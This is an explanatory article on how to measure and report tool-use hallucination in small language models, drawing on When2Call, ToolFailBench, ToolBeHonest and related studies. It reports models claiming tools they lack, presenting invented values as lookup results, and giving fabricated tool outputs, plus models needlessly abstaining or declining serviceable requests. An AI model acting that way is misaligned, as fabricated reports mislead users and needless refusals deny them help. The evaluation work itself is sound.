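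In *Qwen3 Fabricates Tool Results and Ignores Safety Contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the author searched replies for phrases such as "I searched" and compared them with the log of tool calls. In one test, the author asked Qwen3 32B for Apple's share price without listing any tools. The model's reasoning stated that it had a `get_stock_price` tool, and its answer gave the price as $193.67.

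That reply also shows a weakness of searching for phrases. The sentence visible to the user gave the price without mentioning a lookup. The false claim about the tool appeared only in the reasoning, which many applications hide. The tester should label the visible text and record claims in the reasoning separately.

The rate of false claims ranged from 0% to 16.7% across five models, but each condition had only 6 to 14 trials, so one or two replies could account for most of the differences. The post concludes that Qwen3 failed and the Llama models passed, yet Llama 4 Scout had the same 16.7% rate as Qwen3.

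*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* covers 13 agents. The share of traces in which an agent reported tool results although no tool call had run ranged from 0% to 42.5%, and the study gives these figures as lower bounds. Much of this happened because the software accepted a final answer before running the requested action, so the rates reflect the software as well as the models.

### Asking the model, scoring prewritten replies or letting it write

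In the methods described so far, the model writes its own replies, as it would in use. Two other methods take less work, and they can give different results.

The first method is to ask the model whether it can fulfil the request. Yang and colleagues showed models a conversation and a tool list and asked them to answer "Yes" or "No". They then had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 continue the API-Bank conversations normally, and counted a tool call as "Yes" and no tool call as "No".

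They scored both methods out of 100 with F1, which combines the share of impossible requests the model caught with the share of its "No" answers that were right. When the right tool was missing, GPT-4 scored 87.3 on the direct question but 77.2 in conversation. When a detail was missing, the scores were closer, at 89.3 and 86.8. The two methods agreed on 85% of the items with a missing tool and 88% of those with a missing detail.

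GPT-3.5 did not always follow this pattern. When a detail was missing, its F1 rose from 36.6 on the direct question to 49.9 in conversation. Neither model is small, so the results give only a rough idea of how a 3-billion-parameter model would behave.

The conversation scores are also seriously limited as a measure of direct answers. Yang and colleagues' method counted a made-up share price as a sign that the model had recognised the problem, because the answer contained no tool call. Models may therefore have handled impossible requests worse in conversation than these scores suggest.

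*DelegationBench* found a similar gap between judging and acting. In the same 48 scenarios, every model asked the user for input less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. The two settings differed in other ways, such as the response format and whether the model saw the proposed action, so the change from judging to acting may not explain the whole gap. Either way, a model's answers to a direct question are poor evidence of how often it will make something up.

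The other method that needs few resources is the main one in When2Call. Ross and colleagues prepared four replies to each request, one of each type. They then calculated which one the model was most likely to write.

This is possible because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tester gives the model the prompt followed by one of the prepared replies and reads off the probability of each token in turn. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole reply. In practice the software adds their logarithms, which gives the same ranking and avoids extremely small numbers. For a reply *r* made up of tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the log-probability is:

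log P(*r* | prompt) = Σᵢ log P(*t*ᵢ | prompt, *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁)

Every extra token lowers the total log-probability or leaves it the same, so longer replies tend to score lower. One correction is to divide the total by the reply's length in bytes (about one per letter in English). Suppose the direct answer to the pollen question has 40 bytes and a log-probability of −20, while the abstention has 120 bytes and a log-probability of −48. The direct answer has the higher total, but the abstention scores higher per byte, at −0.4 against −0.5.

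The correction can change the measured accuracy a lot. Ross and colleagues report an accuracy of 46.1% for Llama 3.1 70B with the correction. The accuracy calculated from their table of the model's choices, which apparently uses the uncorrected totals, is about 38%.

Scoring prepared replies is fast and repeatable, and nobody has to classify free text. However, the tester has to write the tool call in the format each model expects, or the unfamiliar syntax will lower the call's probability. The method also needs token probabilities, which are available for an open model on a laptop but not for many proprietary models.

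The method's main weakness is that the model may never write any of the four replies. It might word its reply differently, or mix an apology with a guess. The method also can't reveal the parser and format faults that a user would encounter, because the software never has to read or run a call.

### Comparing prepared replies with a judge

Ross and colleagues also had models write their own replies to 300 of the items and used GPT-4 Turbo to sort these replies into the same four types. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies raised its F1 from 31.9 to 52.4 with prepared replies, and from 34.8 to 66.1 when it wrote its own.

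They attribute the larger gap to wording. The trained model had learned particular ways of declining and asking, so it may have given too little probability to the prepared versions. They recommend using a judge for models trained this way.

Part of the gap may instead come from how the scores were averaged. When2Call reports the mean of the F1 scores for each response type, and the published counts show that the 52.4 covers all four types. Direct answers are never correct in this test, so that type always scores zero and a perfect model would get only 75.

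At least some of the judge's scores must leave that type out. GPT-4o's reported F1 is 61.3 and its accuracy is 61.3%, but a mean F1 over four types could not exceed 57 at that accuracy. Averaged over three types, the trained model's score with prepared replies would be 69.9. If the judge's 66.1 is also a mean over three, the two methods give nearly the same score, with the judge's slightly lower. Comparing the methods requires the number of replies of each type as well as the F1.

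### Checking the judge

Like a person, a judge needs the tool list and the trace as well as the reply, and even then its labels need checking. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* compared 17 combinations of judge and instructions with human labels. Agreement ranged from 0.21 to 0.72 (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so the choice of judge and instructions can matter a lot. Sorting replies into four types should be easier than the task those judges had, which was to decide whether an answer was correct using only a vague description of the task.

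Soni combines a rule-based program with two judges from different developers and takes the majority label. One judge was about 6 percentage points stricter than the other on average, which a tester using only one of them would not have seen. For a small test, it is probably enough to label about a hundred replies by hand, including plenty of mixed ones, and compare those labels with the judge's.

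Newer data sets label the exact unsupported words, known as spans. *ToolHACE* has 48,741 labelled examples, most of which its developers made by altering correct tool-based conversations. In the reply "I can't look up pollen counts, but today's is about 40 grains per cubic metre," a span label would mark only the second half. Marking the span shows why a mixed reply received its label and makes disagreements between graders easier to settle.

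Span labels can also be used to train a small model as a detector. After training on *ToolHACE*, a version of Qwen3.5 with 2 billion parameters found the unsupported words with an average F1 of about 79, compared with 68 for the best general-purpose model that the developers tested without examples. A detector of that size could run on the same laptop as the model under test. Training on hallucination data from outside tool use worked much less well.

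In an early version of the data set, 99% of the replies claiming an unavailable tool or action ended with a sentence beginning "Would you like", so an automatic detector could have recognised them from that phrase alone. The developers reworded those sentences and added similar ones to the correct replies. Human reviewers agreed with 90% of the labels in this category, the lowest rate among the five categories.

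*ToolHACE* covers replies written after a tool has returned a result, so a detector trained on it has learned to compare a reply with that result. A hallucinated direct answer has no tool result to compare with. Before using such a detector on missing-tool or missing-detail cases, a tester should try it on hand-labelled replies from those cases.

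## Calculating the hallucination rate

Once every reply has a label, the tester can calculate a rate:

direct-answer hallucination rate = hallucinated direct answers ÷ test questions in a stated set

The labels settle the top of the fraction. The tester chooses the bottom, and that choice can more than double the result.

### Four rates from one table

Ross and colleagues published the full counts for Qwen 2.5 7B on When2Call's 3,652 questions. The rows below show the correct response, and the columns show what the model chose.

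| Correct response | Direct answer | Tool call | Follow-up question | Abstention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 14 | 1,078 | 201 | 2 | 1,295 |
| Follow-up question (missing detail) | 16 | 410 | 634 | 2 | 1,062 |
| Abstention (missing tool) | 119 | 453 | 645 | 78 | 1,295 |

A direct answer is never correct in this test, so all 149 in the first column count as hallucinated. They give at least four different rates:

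- **Over all questions:** 149 / 3,652 = 4.1%.
- **Over questions with a missing tool or detail:** (16 + 119) / 2,357 = 5.7%.
- **Over missing-tool questions:** 119 / 1,295 = 9.2%.
- **Over wrong replies to missing-tool questions:** 119 / 1,217 = 9.8%.

The 4.1% depends on how many questions of each type the test contains. Adding another thousand requests that the tools can serve would lower it without any change in the model. The 5.7% also depends on the mix of questions, because it averages 9.2% for missing tools with 1.5% (16 / 1,062) for missing details. Those two rates are more useful separately, because they show that this model rarely makes up an answer when only a detail is missing. A developer should therefore look first at the missing-tool cases.

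The 9.8% is the share of the model's wrong replies that are hallucinated direct answers, so it can rise when the model improves. Suppose further training taught the model to abstain on 600 of the missing-tool questions where it now asks a pointless follow-up question. Its wrong replies would fall from 1,217 to 617, and the share would rise to 19.3%, even though the number of hallucinated direct answers would still be 119.

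These counts record choices among four prepared replies. Mixtral wrote the direct answers, with instructions to guess any missing information and leave out disclaimers. The 9.2% is the share of missing-tool questions on which Qwen assigned a higher probability to a confident, made-up answer than to any of the other three replies. Qwen might write such answers itself more or less often than that.

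### From test questions to real requests

Developers can also use the separate rates for each question type to estimate how many made-up answers users will see. Suppose the weather assistant runs on this model and receives 1,000 requests: 900 that the tool can serve, 50 that lack a needed detail and 50 that need a missing tool. Multiplying each group by its rate from the table gives about 10, 1 and 5 made-up answers, or roughly 15 in total before rounding. About two-thirds of them would come from requests that `get_weather` could have handled, because there are many more of those requests, even though their rate is low (14 / 1,295 = 1.1%).

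A user who has just received a direct answer might ask how likely it is that the model made it up. That is a different fraction: hallucinated direct answers divided by all direct answers. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) makes the same distinction for multiple-choice questions, dividing wrong answers either by all questions or only by those the model answered. The two rates are linked:

rate over all questions = share of questions answered × error rate among the answers

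Suppose the assistant also receives 300 general-knowledge questions, such as which country Lisbon is in, and answers them all correctly. It has now answered 315 of 1,300 requests directly (24.2%), and 15 of those answers (4.8%) are made up. Multiplying the two percentages shows that 1.2% of all requests received a made-up answer.

When2Call can't measure the second rate, because it would be 100% for every model that gave even one direct answer. Measuring it requires control questions that need no tool, in roughly the proportion that real users ask them.

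### How precise the rate is

Another 1,295 questions written in the same way would give a slightly different figure from 9.2%. A confidence interval shows how large the difference is likely to be. Soni uses the Wilson interval for ToolFailBench, and it suits hallucination rates because it still works when the counts are small. For a rate *p* measured on *n* questions, its ends are:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

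For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 119/1,295 and *n* = 1,295, the centre is 9.3% and the distance to each end is 1.6 percentage points, so the interval runs from 7.7% to 10.9%. If a tester repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the model's true rate on questions of that kind.

Smaller tests are much less precise. Nine hallucinations in 100 questions give an interval of 4.8% to 16.2%. A tester needs roughly 350 questions to get within about 3 percentage points of a rate near 9%.

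The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), fails when a test finds no hallucinations. For zero hallucinations in 50 questions, it gives an interval of 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never hallucinates. The Wilson interval is 0% to 7.1%.

Both formulas treat the questions as independent. Five replies to each of 100 questions provide less information than one reply to each of 500 questions, because a model that makes up a pollen count will probably do so again when asked the same thing. To account for this, the tester can draw 100 questions at random from the set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the rate using all five replies to each. After a few thousand such draws, the middle 95% of the recalculated rates serves as the interval. If many questions concern the same few tools, drawing tools at random and including all the questions about each one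 is safer.

Comparing a model before and after a change needs a different calculation, because both versions answer the same questions. Suppose the rate on 100 questions falls from 20% to 12% because the change fixed 10 questions and broke 2. If the change made no difference, each of those 12 questions would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time. Fixing 18 questions and breaking 10 would lower the rate by the same 8 points, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 18% of the time. The tester should therefore save each question's label from both versions and count the changes in both directions.

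### Companion rates

Each of the other wrong responses needs its own rate and its own set of questions. The figures here are again for Qwen 2.5 7B:

| Rate | Questions it applies to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tool calls | No tools listed | 21% of 258 |
| Invented arguments | Missing detail | 410 / 1,062 = 38.6% |
| Needless abstention | Tools can serve the request | 2 / 1,295 = 0.2% |
| Needless follow-up questions | Tools can serve the request | 201 / 1,295 = 15.5% |

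Ross and colleagues measure invented tool calls on questions with no tools listed, because any tool the model calls there must be made up. When the prompt does list tools, the tester has to compare the name in each call with the list.

The rate for invented arguments uses a similar shortcut, counting every tool call on a missing-detail question. This is reasonable in When2Call because the prepared call comes with its arguments filled in. A model writing its own call might leave the city blank or call another tool, so the tester should check that the call contains a made-up value.

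These rates reveal behavior that the 9.2% figure doesn't capture. On missing-detail questions, the model chose a tool call about 26 times as often as a direct answer. On missing-tool questions, it abstained 78 times in 1,295, or 6.0%. About half of its replies to those questions (645) were follow-up questions, which would send the user looking for a detail that couldn't help.

Some tests report only wrong calls. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes 348 tasks with no matching tool, and Qwen-3.5-9B made a call in 37.4% of them. The equivalent figure from the table above is 453 / 1,295, or 35.0%. Neither rate measures how many of the remaining replies were honest.

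Rates reported alongside the hallucination rate are imprecise when they are based on few questions. The 21% rate for invented tool calls has a 95% interval of about 16% to 26%. Of the 300 questions that Ross and colleagues graded with an LLM judge, only 18 list no tools, so a single reply changes the rate by 5.6 points. They report 26% for GPT-4o, which is impossible with 18 questions because four invented calls would be 22% and five would be 28%. The calculation must have used a different number of questions, and publishing the counts with the percentages would have shown how many.

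### How a model can score zero and still be useless

A model that abstained on every When2Call question would have a direct-answer hallucination rate of 0%, but it would also decline all 1,295 requests that the tools could serve. A model that always called a tool would also score 0%, while inventing an argument for every missing detail. Each would be right on 35.5% of the questions, compared with 49.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B, which sometimes makes up answers.

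Real models show milder versions of both patterns. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), the hallucination rates of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini fell to 0% on a 50-question test when the models were told to abstain if evidence was lacking. The instruction also made them decline 10% of the questions they could have answered.

In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, the small models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave acceptable descriptions in 38.80% of cases, but Llama's hallucination rate was 30.00% and Gemma's was 58.67%. Llama abstained in the remaining 31% or so of cases, and Gemma in about 2.5%. The two models seem to have similar factual knowledge, but Llama abstained far more often when it lacked the answer. That is better for the user, but the hallucination rates alone could not show whether Llama abstained more or had more knowledge.

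Soni reports the opposite pattern. Llama-3.1-8B failed to make a needed call less often than Qwen2.5-7B did (20.64% against 28.53%), but it also called a tool on 98.39% of the control questions that needed none, while Qwen2.5-7B never did. Llama's lower failure rate is therefore not evidence of better judgment, because it called tools almost regardless of the question.

Combining right answers, wrong answers and abstentions into one score doesn't fully solve the problem. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, subtract the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones and divide by the number of questions, so a wrong answer cancels a right one and an abstention counts as zero. Only three of the 36 models they tested scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. They note that this behavior is rare in practice, since every model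 attempted at least 42% of the questions. However, training a model against such a score may well produce one that declines every question.

### Why published rates cannot be compared directly

Several tests use "hallucination rate" for other fractions. *The Reasoning Trap* defines its rate as *R* = *H*/*N*, where *N* is the number of questions in a task (296) and *H* is the number of replies that an LLM judge marks as hallucinated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has a rate of 34.8% with no tools listed and 54.7% with a distractor tool. These figures are much higher than the 9.2% from When2Call, but the difference alone is not evidence of a much worse model because the two tests calculate different fractions.

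Most of that gap may come from the instructions to the judge. For the distractor task, the judge must count a reply as hallucinated if it answers the question directly, claims that a missing tool exists, tries to create one, or uses the distractor. The instructions for the no-tool task are almost identical and include the rule about distractors, although that task has none. Both rates therefore combine direct answers with invented tool calls, and the distractor rate also includes misuse of the distractor. The direct-answer rate on the distractor task could be anything up to 54.7%.

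The rule about creating a tool may also flag some harmless replies. A model that wrote a short program for the user to run might get the same label as one that made up a restaurant's address. A follow-up question passes if it makes no false claim about a tool, whereas When2Call marks it as wrong.

Under roughly the same rule, the rate for When2Call's missing-tool questions includes both direct answers and tool calls, so it is (119 + 453) / 1,295 = 44.2%, which is much closer to 54.7%. The remaining difference could come from the questions, the prompts or the use of prepared replies.

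Soni's tool-skip rate is the share of replies without a valid tool call on 750 tasks where the right tool was available. The nearest equivalent in When2Call is the top row of the table, where Qwen chose something other than a tool call in 217 of 1,295 cases (16.8%). Only 14 of those were direct answers, and nearly all the rest were follow-up questions. A model can therefore have a high tool-skip rate because it asks too many questions, even if it rarely makes up an answer.

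Another kind of rate divides by the model's failures. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MedMemoryBench*, test systems that store a patient's history for a health assistant. Their hallucination rate is the share of wrong replies in which the system gave an answer instead of declining:

hallucination rate = wrong replies that are not refusals ÷ all wrong replies

The hallucination rates range from 60% to 92%. Two memory systems, Letta and ReMem, score 80% and 60%, but a patient would receive a confident wrong answer about equally often from either, assuming that the published accuracy and hallucination figures describe the same runs. This is because the rate is a share of wrong replies, and Letta gives fewer wrong replies. Multiplying each system's error rate by its hallucination rate for each of the five question types with open answers, and then averaging, gives about 41% for both.

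The same arithmetic applies to *AA-Omniscience*, in which Jackson and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. The model answered 39% of the questions correctly, and the 81% applies only to the other 61%, so it gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions.

The formula in *MedMemoryBench* does not work for missing-tool questions. The correct reply to these questions is a refusal, so every wrong reply is a non-refusal, and any model that makes at least one mistake gets a hallucination rate of 100%.

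The table below applies these rules to the same 1,295 replies from Qwen 2.5 7B. It also includes a two-label rule that counts every reply except an abstention as a hallucination.

| What counts as a hallucination | Fraction | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A direct answer | 119 / 1,295 | 9.2% |
| A direct answer or any tool call | 572 / 1,295 | 44.2% |
| Anything except an abstention | 1,217 / 1,295 | 94.0% |
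| Any wrong reply that isn't a refusal, as a share of wrong replies | 1,217 / 1,217 | 100% |

Readers comparing two published rates should first look for the counts behind them and recalculate both rates with the same rule. If a paper gives only the combined rate, they cannot calculate the direct-answer rate from it.

### When a direct answer might be acceptable

All the When2Call rates count every direct answer as wrong, which is why the test leaves out arithmetic. Ross and colleagues write that a test covering such tasks would have to let users interpret the scores according to their own preferences about speed and accuracy.

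Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, define the need for a tool separately for each model. They have the model answer each question ten times without tools, and count the tool as needed for that question unless all ten answers are correct. They then offer the tool and record whether the model calls it.

The definition makes a large difference to the rate on the 4,000 arithmetic problems. Qwen3-8B answered 2,036 of them without calling the calculator. Counting every direct answer as a hallucination would give a rate of 50.9%. But the model had solved 1,896 of those problems ten times out of ten. The other 140 are 3.5% of all the problems, or 24.2% of the 578 for which it needed the calculator. For the weaker Llama-3.2-3B, the share of all problems falls only from 71.9% to 39.0%, because more of its direct answers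 were to problems it couldn't reliably solve.

Requiring ten correct answers out of ten is strict. A model that gets a problem right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of passing. Direct answers counted as hallucinated under this definition may therefore often be correct, and "unreliable" describes them better.

The choice of definition hardly matters for questions about tomorrow's weather or a customer's orders, since no model will answer them correctly ten times in a row without a lookup. It matters more for the 940 When2Call questions that need neither real-time information nor a database. Because a small model takes little compute to run, a tester can apply the ten-run check to any of those questions that have a known answer.

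Ross and colleagues think that abstaining is probably still the better reply to the partly answerable questions they found, but accept that this is more subjective. If the share in their sample (3 of 50, or 6%) applies to all 1,295 missing-tool questions, about 78 are partly answerable. In the worst case, Qwen answered all of them directly, and they account for 78 of its 119 direct answers. Leaving these questions out would reduce the rate from 9.2% to a little over 3%, well below the bottom of the confidence interval.

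The interval measures only sampling error, so it doesn't account for wrong labels. Reading the 119 questions that the model answered directly, to check their labels, would improve this estimate more than adding another thousand questions to the test.

### What to report beside the rate

- **The counts:** give both numbers in the fraction, separately for missing-tool and missing-detail questions, with a 95% interval for each rate.
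- **Every other label:** include empty and unreadable outputs, so that the categories add up to 100%. Soni does this for the tasks that need a tool, which lets a reader check each row by addition.
- **The control results:** give the rates of needless abstention and needless follow-up questions from the same run, and the share of no-tool questions that the model answered correctly.
- **The source of the replies:** state whether the model wrote them or chose among prepared ones, how many replies it gave to each question, and which prompt, settings and software produced them.
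- **The screening:** explain how the questions were checked for answers that the model could have known, and how many direct answers someone read by hand.

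## Failure patterns found in published tests

In published tests, a small model that can't fulfil a request usually calls an unsuitable tool or asks a question that can't help, rather than making up an answer. Made-up answers are still common enough to matter, and their frequency depends on the model family and the test as well as the number of parameters. The most detailed results cover models from 2024, so their percentages are out of date. Tests from 2026 include current small models but distinguish fewer kinds of reply.

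### Replies when the right tool is missing

Besides the figures for Qwen 2.5 7B, Ross and colleagues published full When2Call counts for four models that had not trained on the test's data. The table shows what these models chose on the 1,295 missing-tool questions, where abstaining was the only correct choice. As before, they chose from prepared replies.

| Model (2024) | Direct answer | Tool call | Follow-up question | Abstention |
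|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.7% | 79.5% | 8.9% | 3.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 12.5% | 36.9% | 46.3% | 4.3% |
| Minitron 8B | 14.0% | 41.5% | 27.7% | 16.8% |
| xLAM 7B | 19.2% | 24.2% | 43.9% | 12.7% |

Minitron 8B is a base model that Ross and colleagues trained on ordinary tool-calling data. xLAM 7B comes from a family built for tool-using agents. All four models chose direct answers less often than either tool calls or follow-up questions.

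Llama 3.1 70B has the lowest direct-answer rate (7.7%) mainly because it called a tool on four questions out of five. It replied in text only 265 times, and 100 of those replies (38%) were made-up answers. That share was 14% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 25% for xLAM 7B. If a developer stopped the Llama model from making wrong calls without also teaching it to abstain, its direct-answer rate could rise well above 7.7%.

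More parameters did not help the Qwen models. The 72-billion-parameter version gave direct answers to 12.5% of these questions and the 7-billion-parameter version to 9.2%, a larger difference than chance would easily explain.

Direct answers were rarer when only a detail was missing. They made up 0.4% of choices for Llama 3.1 70B, 1.1% for Qwen 2.5 72B, 1.7% for Minitron 8B and 5.9% for xLAM 7B. The main error was calling a tool with an invented argument, which Llama 3.1 70B did 95% of the time and Minitron 8B 69%. Qwen 2.5 72B and xLAM 7B did this about a third of the time and correctly asked for the missing detail in more than 60% of cases.

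xLAM 7B also gave direct answers to 10.3% of the requests that its tools could serve, while none of the other three exceeded 1%. Its training for agents evidently did not stop it from answering without a tool. Yet it had the best score of any open model in the study on BFCL's irrelevance category, where it correctly made no call on 79.8% of items.

These two results are consistent because a made-up answer counts as a pass on an irrelevance item. Qwen 2.5 72B scored 61.1% in the irrelevance category, Qwen 2.5 7B 51.4% and Llama 3.1 70B 36.5%. Among these three models and xLAM 7B, those with higher irrelevance scores also had higher direct-answer rates on When2Call. Minitron 8B is an exception, with a low irrelevance score (36.3%) and a fairly high direct-answer rate. A developer who chose among the five by irrelevance score would have picked the one that made up the most answers, though five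 models are too few to establish a rule.

For models under 7 billion parameters, Ross and colleagues reported only overall scores and the rate of invented tool calls, with no such breakdown.

### Invented tools and model size

On When2Call's 258 questions with no tools listed, the rate of invented tool calls follows a different pattern in each family:

| Family (2024) | Invented tool calls, from smallest model to largest |
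|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 43% (1B), 52% (3B), 67% (8B), 57% (70B) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 20% (0.5B), 23% (1.5B), 23% (3B), 21% (7B), 21% (14B), 17% (32B), 23% (72B) |
| xLAM | 40% (1B), 24% (7B), 13% (8x7B), 9% (8x22B) |

Only the xLAM rates fall steadily with size. With 258 questions, each Qwen figure has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so all seven Qwen models could have the same true rate. The Llama rates rise with size up to 8 billion parameters, and the 70-billion-parameter model still has a higher rate than the smallest one.

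Qwen 2.5 0.5B produced a correct tool call for only 22.9% of the BFCL requests that needed one, compared with 69.3% for the 72B model. The low rates for the smallest Qwen models therefore don't mean that they are good at using tools.

In *Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent and Intra-Family Non-Monotonic*, Akash and Gupta tested six sizes of the newer Qwen3 family in BFCL's longer conversations. They measured the share of tool calls that named a nonexistent tool. The rate was 0% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, reached 1.87% at 14 billion and returned to 0% at 32 billion. Five versions of Anthropic's Claude models made no such error in 2,599 calls.

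The rise and fall across the Qwen3 sizes is based on very few errors. Akash and Gupta report 14 invented calls among 973 in their pooled Qwen3 results, so a few different calls could have changed which size looked worst.

These rates are far lower than those on When2Call, but the two tests measure different things. Akash and Gupta calculated their rates per call, in conversations that normally list several real tools. Ross and colleagues calculated theirs per question. None of their questions listed a tool, and one of the four prepared replies was always a tool call. A model might rarely misname a tool when it can copy from a list and still make one up when the list is missing.

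### Spotting a missing detail

Yang and colleagues found a much larger gap between small and large models when they asked the models to answer yes or no on whether the listed tools could serve a request. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for seven of the ten models when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Model | Detail removed, API-Bank | Detail removed, ToolBench | Tool swapped, API-Bank | Tool swapped, ToolBench |
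|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-small | 4.1 | 0.5 | 36.8 | 14.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.1 | 5.4 | 62.2 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | 29.7 | 10.9 | 58.6 | 52.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6 | 5.4 | 71.3 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.1 | 74.9 | 81.2 | 77.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.4 | 35.2 | 88.4 | 73.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.7 | 70.9 | 86.2 | 75.1 |

The first four models, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters, almost always classified ToolBench requests with a missing detail as ones the tools could serve. The published F1 and accuracy imply that Phi-3-small detected only one of roughly 390 altered requests. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B each detected about 3%, and Qwen2 7B about 6%.

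The F1 scores of the two best models on those requests don't show how their errors differed. Assuming about equal numbers of altered and unaltered requests, GPT-4o caught about 62% of the altered ones and wrongly rejected about 13% of the others. Llama 3.1 70B caught about 85% but wrongly rejected about 42%. Its F1 is higher because answering "No" often tends to raise the score, and a model that always said "No" would score 67.

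Large proprietary models could fail too. On the same ToolBench requests, GPT-4 scored 27.2 and GPT-3.5 only 3.0, although GPT-4 scored 89.3 on API-Bank.

Yang and colleagues attribute ToolBench's difficulty to the complexity of real-world tools. The length of its requests may also matter, because one missing value is probably easier to overlook in a long message that asks for several things. The altered user messages average 51 words in ToolBench and 19 in API-Bank, and the ToolBench prompts list more tools.

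Every small model did better when the tool was missing than when a detail was missing. On ToolBench, Llama 3.1 8B detected about 40% of the swapped tools. A model can detect a swap by comparing the request with the tools' descriptions, but to detect a missing detail it has to check each required parameter against what the user wrote.

The nine people who checked a sample of the API-Bank items were 81% accurate on each type of change, plus or minus about 8 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B came close on swapped tools, with 76.1% accuracy. When details were removed, its accuracy was 52.6%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

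A wrong "Yes" in this test means the model would probably call the tool anyway, so it suggests invented arguments more than direct answers. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues tested whether models detect the missing detail after such a call. They showed four GPT models 100 API-Bank requests that lacked a detail, along with the result of a tool call. GPT-4o mini correctly judged the information insufficient in 97% of cases when the call had failed with an error, but in only 45% when the call had succeeded with an invented value. The rate fell from 96% to 7% for GPT-3.5, and only from 96% to 79% for GPT-4o.

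GPT-3.5 scored high after errors because it reacted to the error itself. When the request was complete but the call had failed for another reason, it was right in only 13% of cases, because it usually concluded that the information was insufficient. Nobody tested small models this way, but the result suggests that a model could have more trouble detecting the mistake when a call with an invented city succeeds.

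### Judging whether a task is solvable

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ToolBeHonest*, tried to find where a model goes wrong when its tools are inadequate. They collected 700 examples through several rounds of manual annotation and tested models at three levels:

1. **Solvability detection:** the model decides whether the listed tools are enough for the task.
2. **Solution planning:** the model sets out the steps for the task in order.
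3. **Missing-tool analysis:** the model works out which tools an unsolvable task would need and what they would do.

According to its code repository, ToolBeHonest (2024) covers three scenarios. In the first, a necessary tool is missing and the model may try to use one that doesn't exist. In the second, the model could use something it should avoid, such as direct access to the operating system, where a mistake could have serious consequences. In the third, a listed tool looks suitable but is too limited for the task.

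According to an online summary of the paper by Zhang and colleagues, models must mark any step that no tool can perform with the option "UnsolvableQuery". Suppose a user asks a weather assistant for the forecast and the pollen count in Lisbon, but no tool provides pollen counts. A correct plan would call `get_weather` for the forecast and choose UnsolvableQuery for the pollen count. This allows a test to detect when a model correctly indicates that a task contains an unsolvable step but marks the wrong one.

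Gemini 1.5 Pro had a total score of 45.3 out of 100, and GPT-4o had 37.0. According to the summary, the open model Llama 3 70B reached 32% of Gemini's score and 40% of GPT-4o's, or about 15 points. Llama 3 70B is far too large to count as small, so size alone did not prevent these failures in 2024. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that more parameters did not guarantee a better score, and that training data and the way a model responds matter too.

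The main source of error was the first-level judgment of whether a task could be done. According to the summary, open models were especially likely to get this wrong, while proprietary models made more of their mistakes in reasoning about the tools. Long replies lowered the open models' scores, whereas proprietary models did well with longer reasoning.

The total score covers planning and analysis as well as the initial judgment, so it can't be converted into a hallucination rate. A model could correctly label a task as impossible and still lose points for misdescribing the missing tool.

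### Skipping a tool that is available

In ToolFailBench, Soni gave 19 models 750 questions that a listed tool could answer and 250 that needed no tool. For the first group, the tool returned a value the model was unlikely to guess, so an answer from memory would usually be wrong. The table shows how often seven of the models skipped a needed call, how often they made the call but did not use the result, and how often they called a tool on questions that needed none.

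| Model | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Called a tool unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6% | 30.4% | 98.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.5% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 26.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.2% | 11.2% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.8% |

Grok 4.3 had the lowest skip rate of the 19 models. Qwen3.5 9B, which is newer and slightly larger than Qwen2.5 7B, was not clearly more likely to use a needed tool in this test. Their skip rates differed by 2 points, which is within the range of chance.

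Llama 3.1 8B skipped fewer calls than either of the small Qwen models, but it ignored the returned value in 30.4% of cases. Skipped calls and ignored results together affected about half of its answers, compared with about a third for Qwen2.5 7B. Checking only whether a model called the tool would rank these models in the wrong order.

Only some skips are made-up answers, and the clearest examples come from two runs that Soni left out of the main ranking. The models glm-4-9b and mistral-7b had no valid executed calls on any question that needed one. In several cases they still began an answer with "Per" and the name of a tool, then gave plausible values that a user would have taken for real lookup results.

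The glm-4-9b run is better evidence than the mistral-7b run because its trace contains no tool calls, while Soni suspects that the parser may have missed some calls by mistral-7b. Neither run includes a count of the made-up answers, so they show what the failure looks like in a small model but not how common it is.

### Holding back when no tool fits

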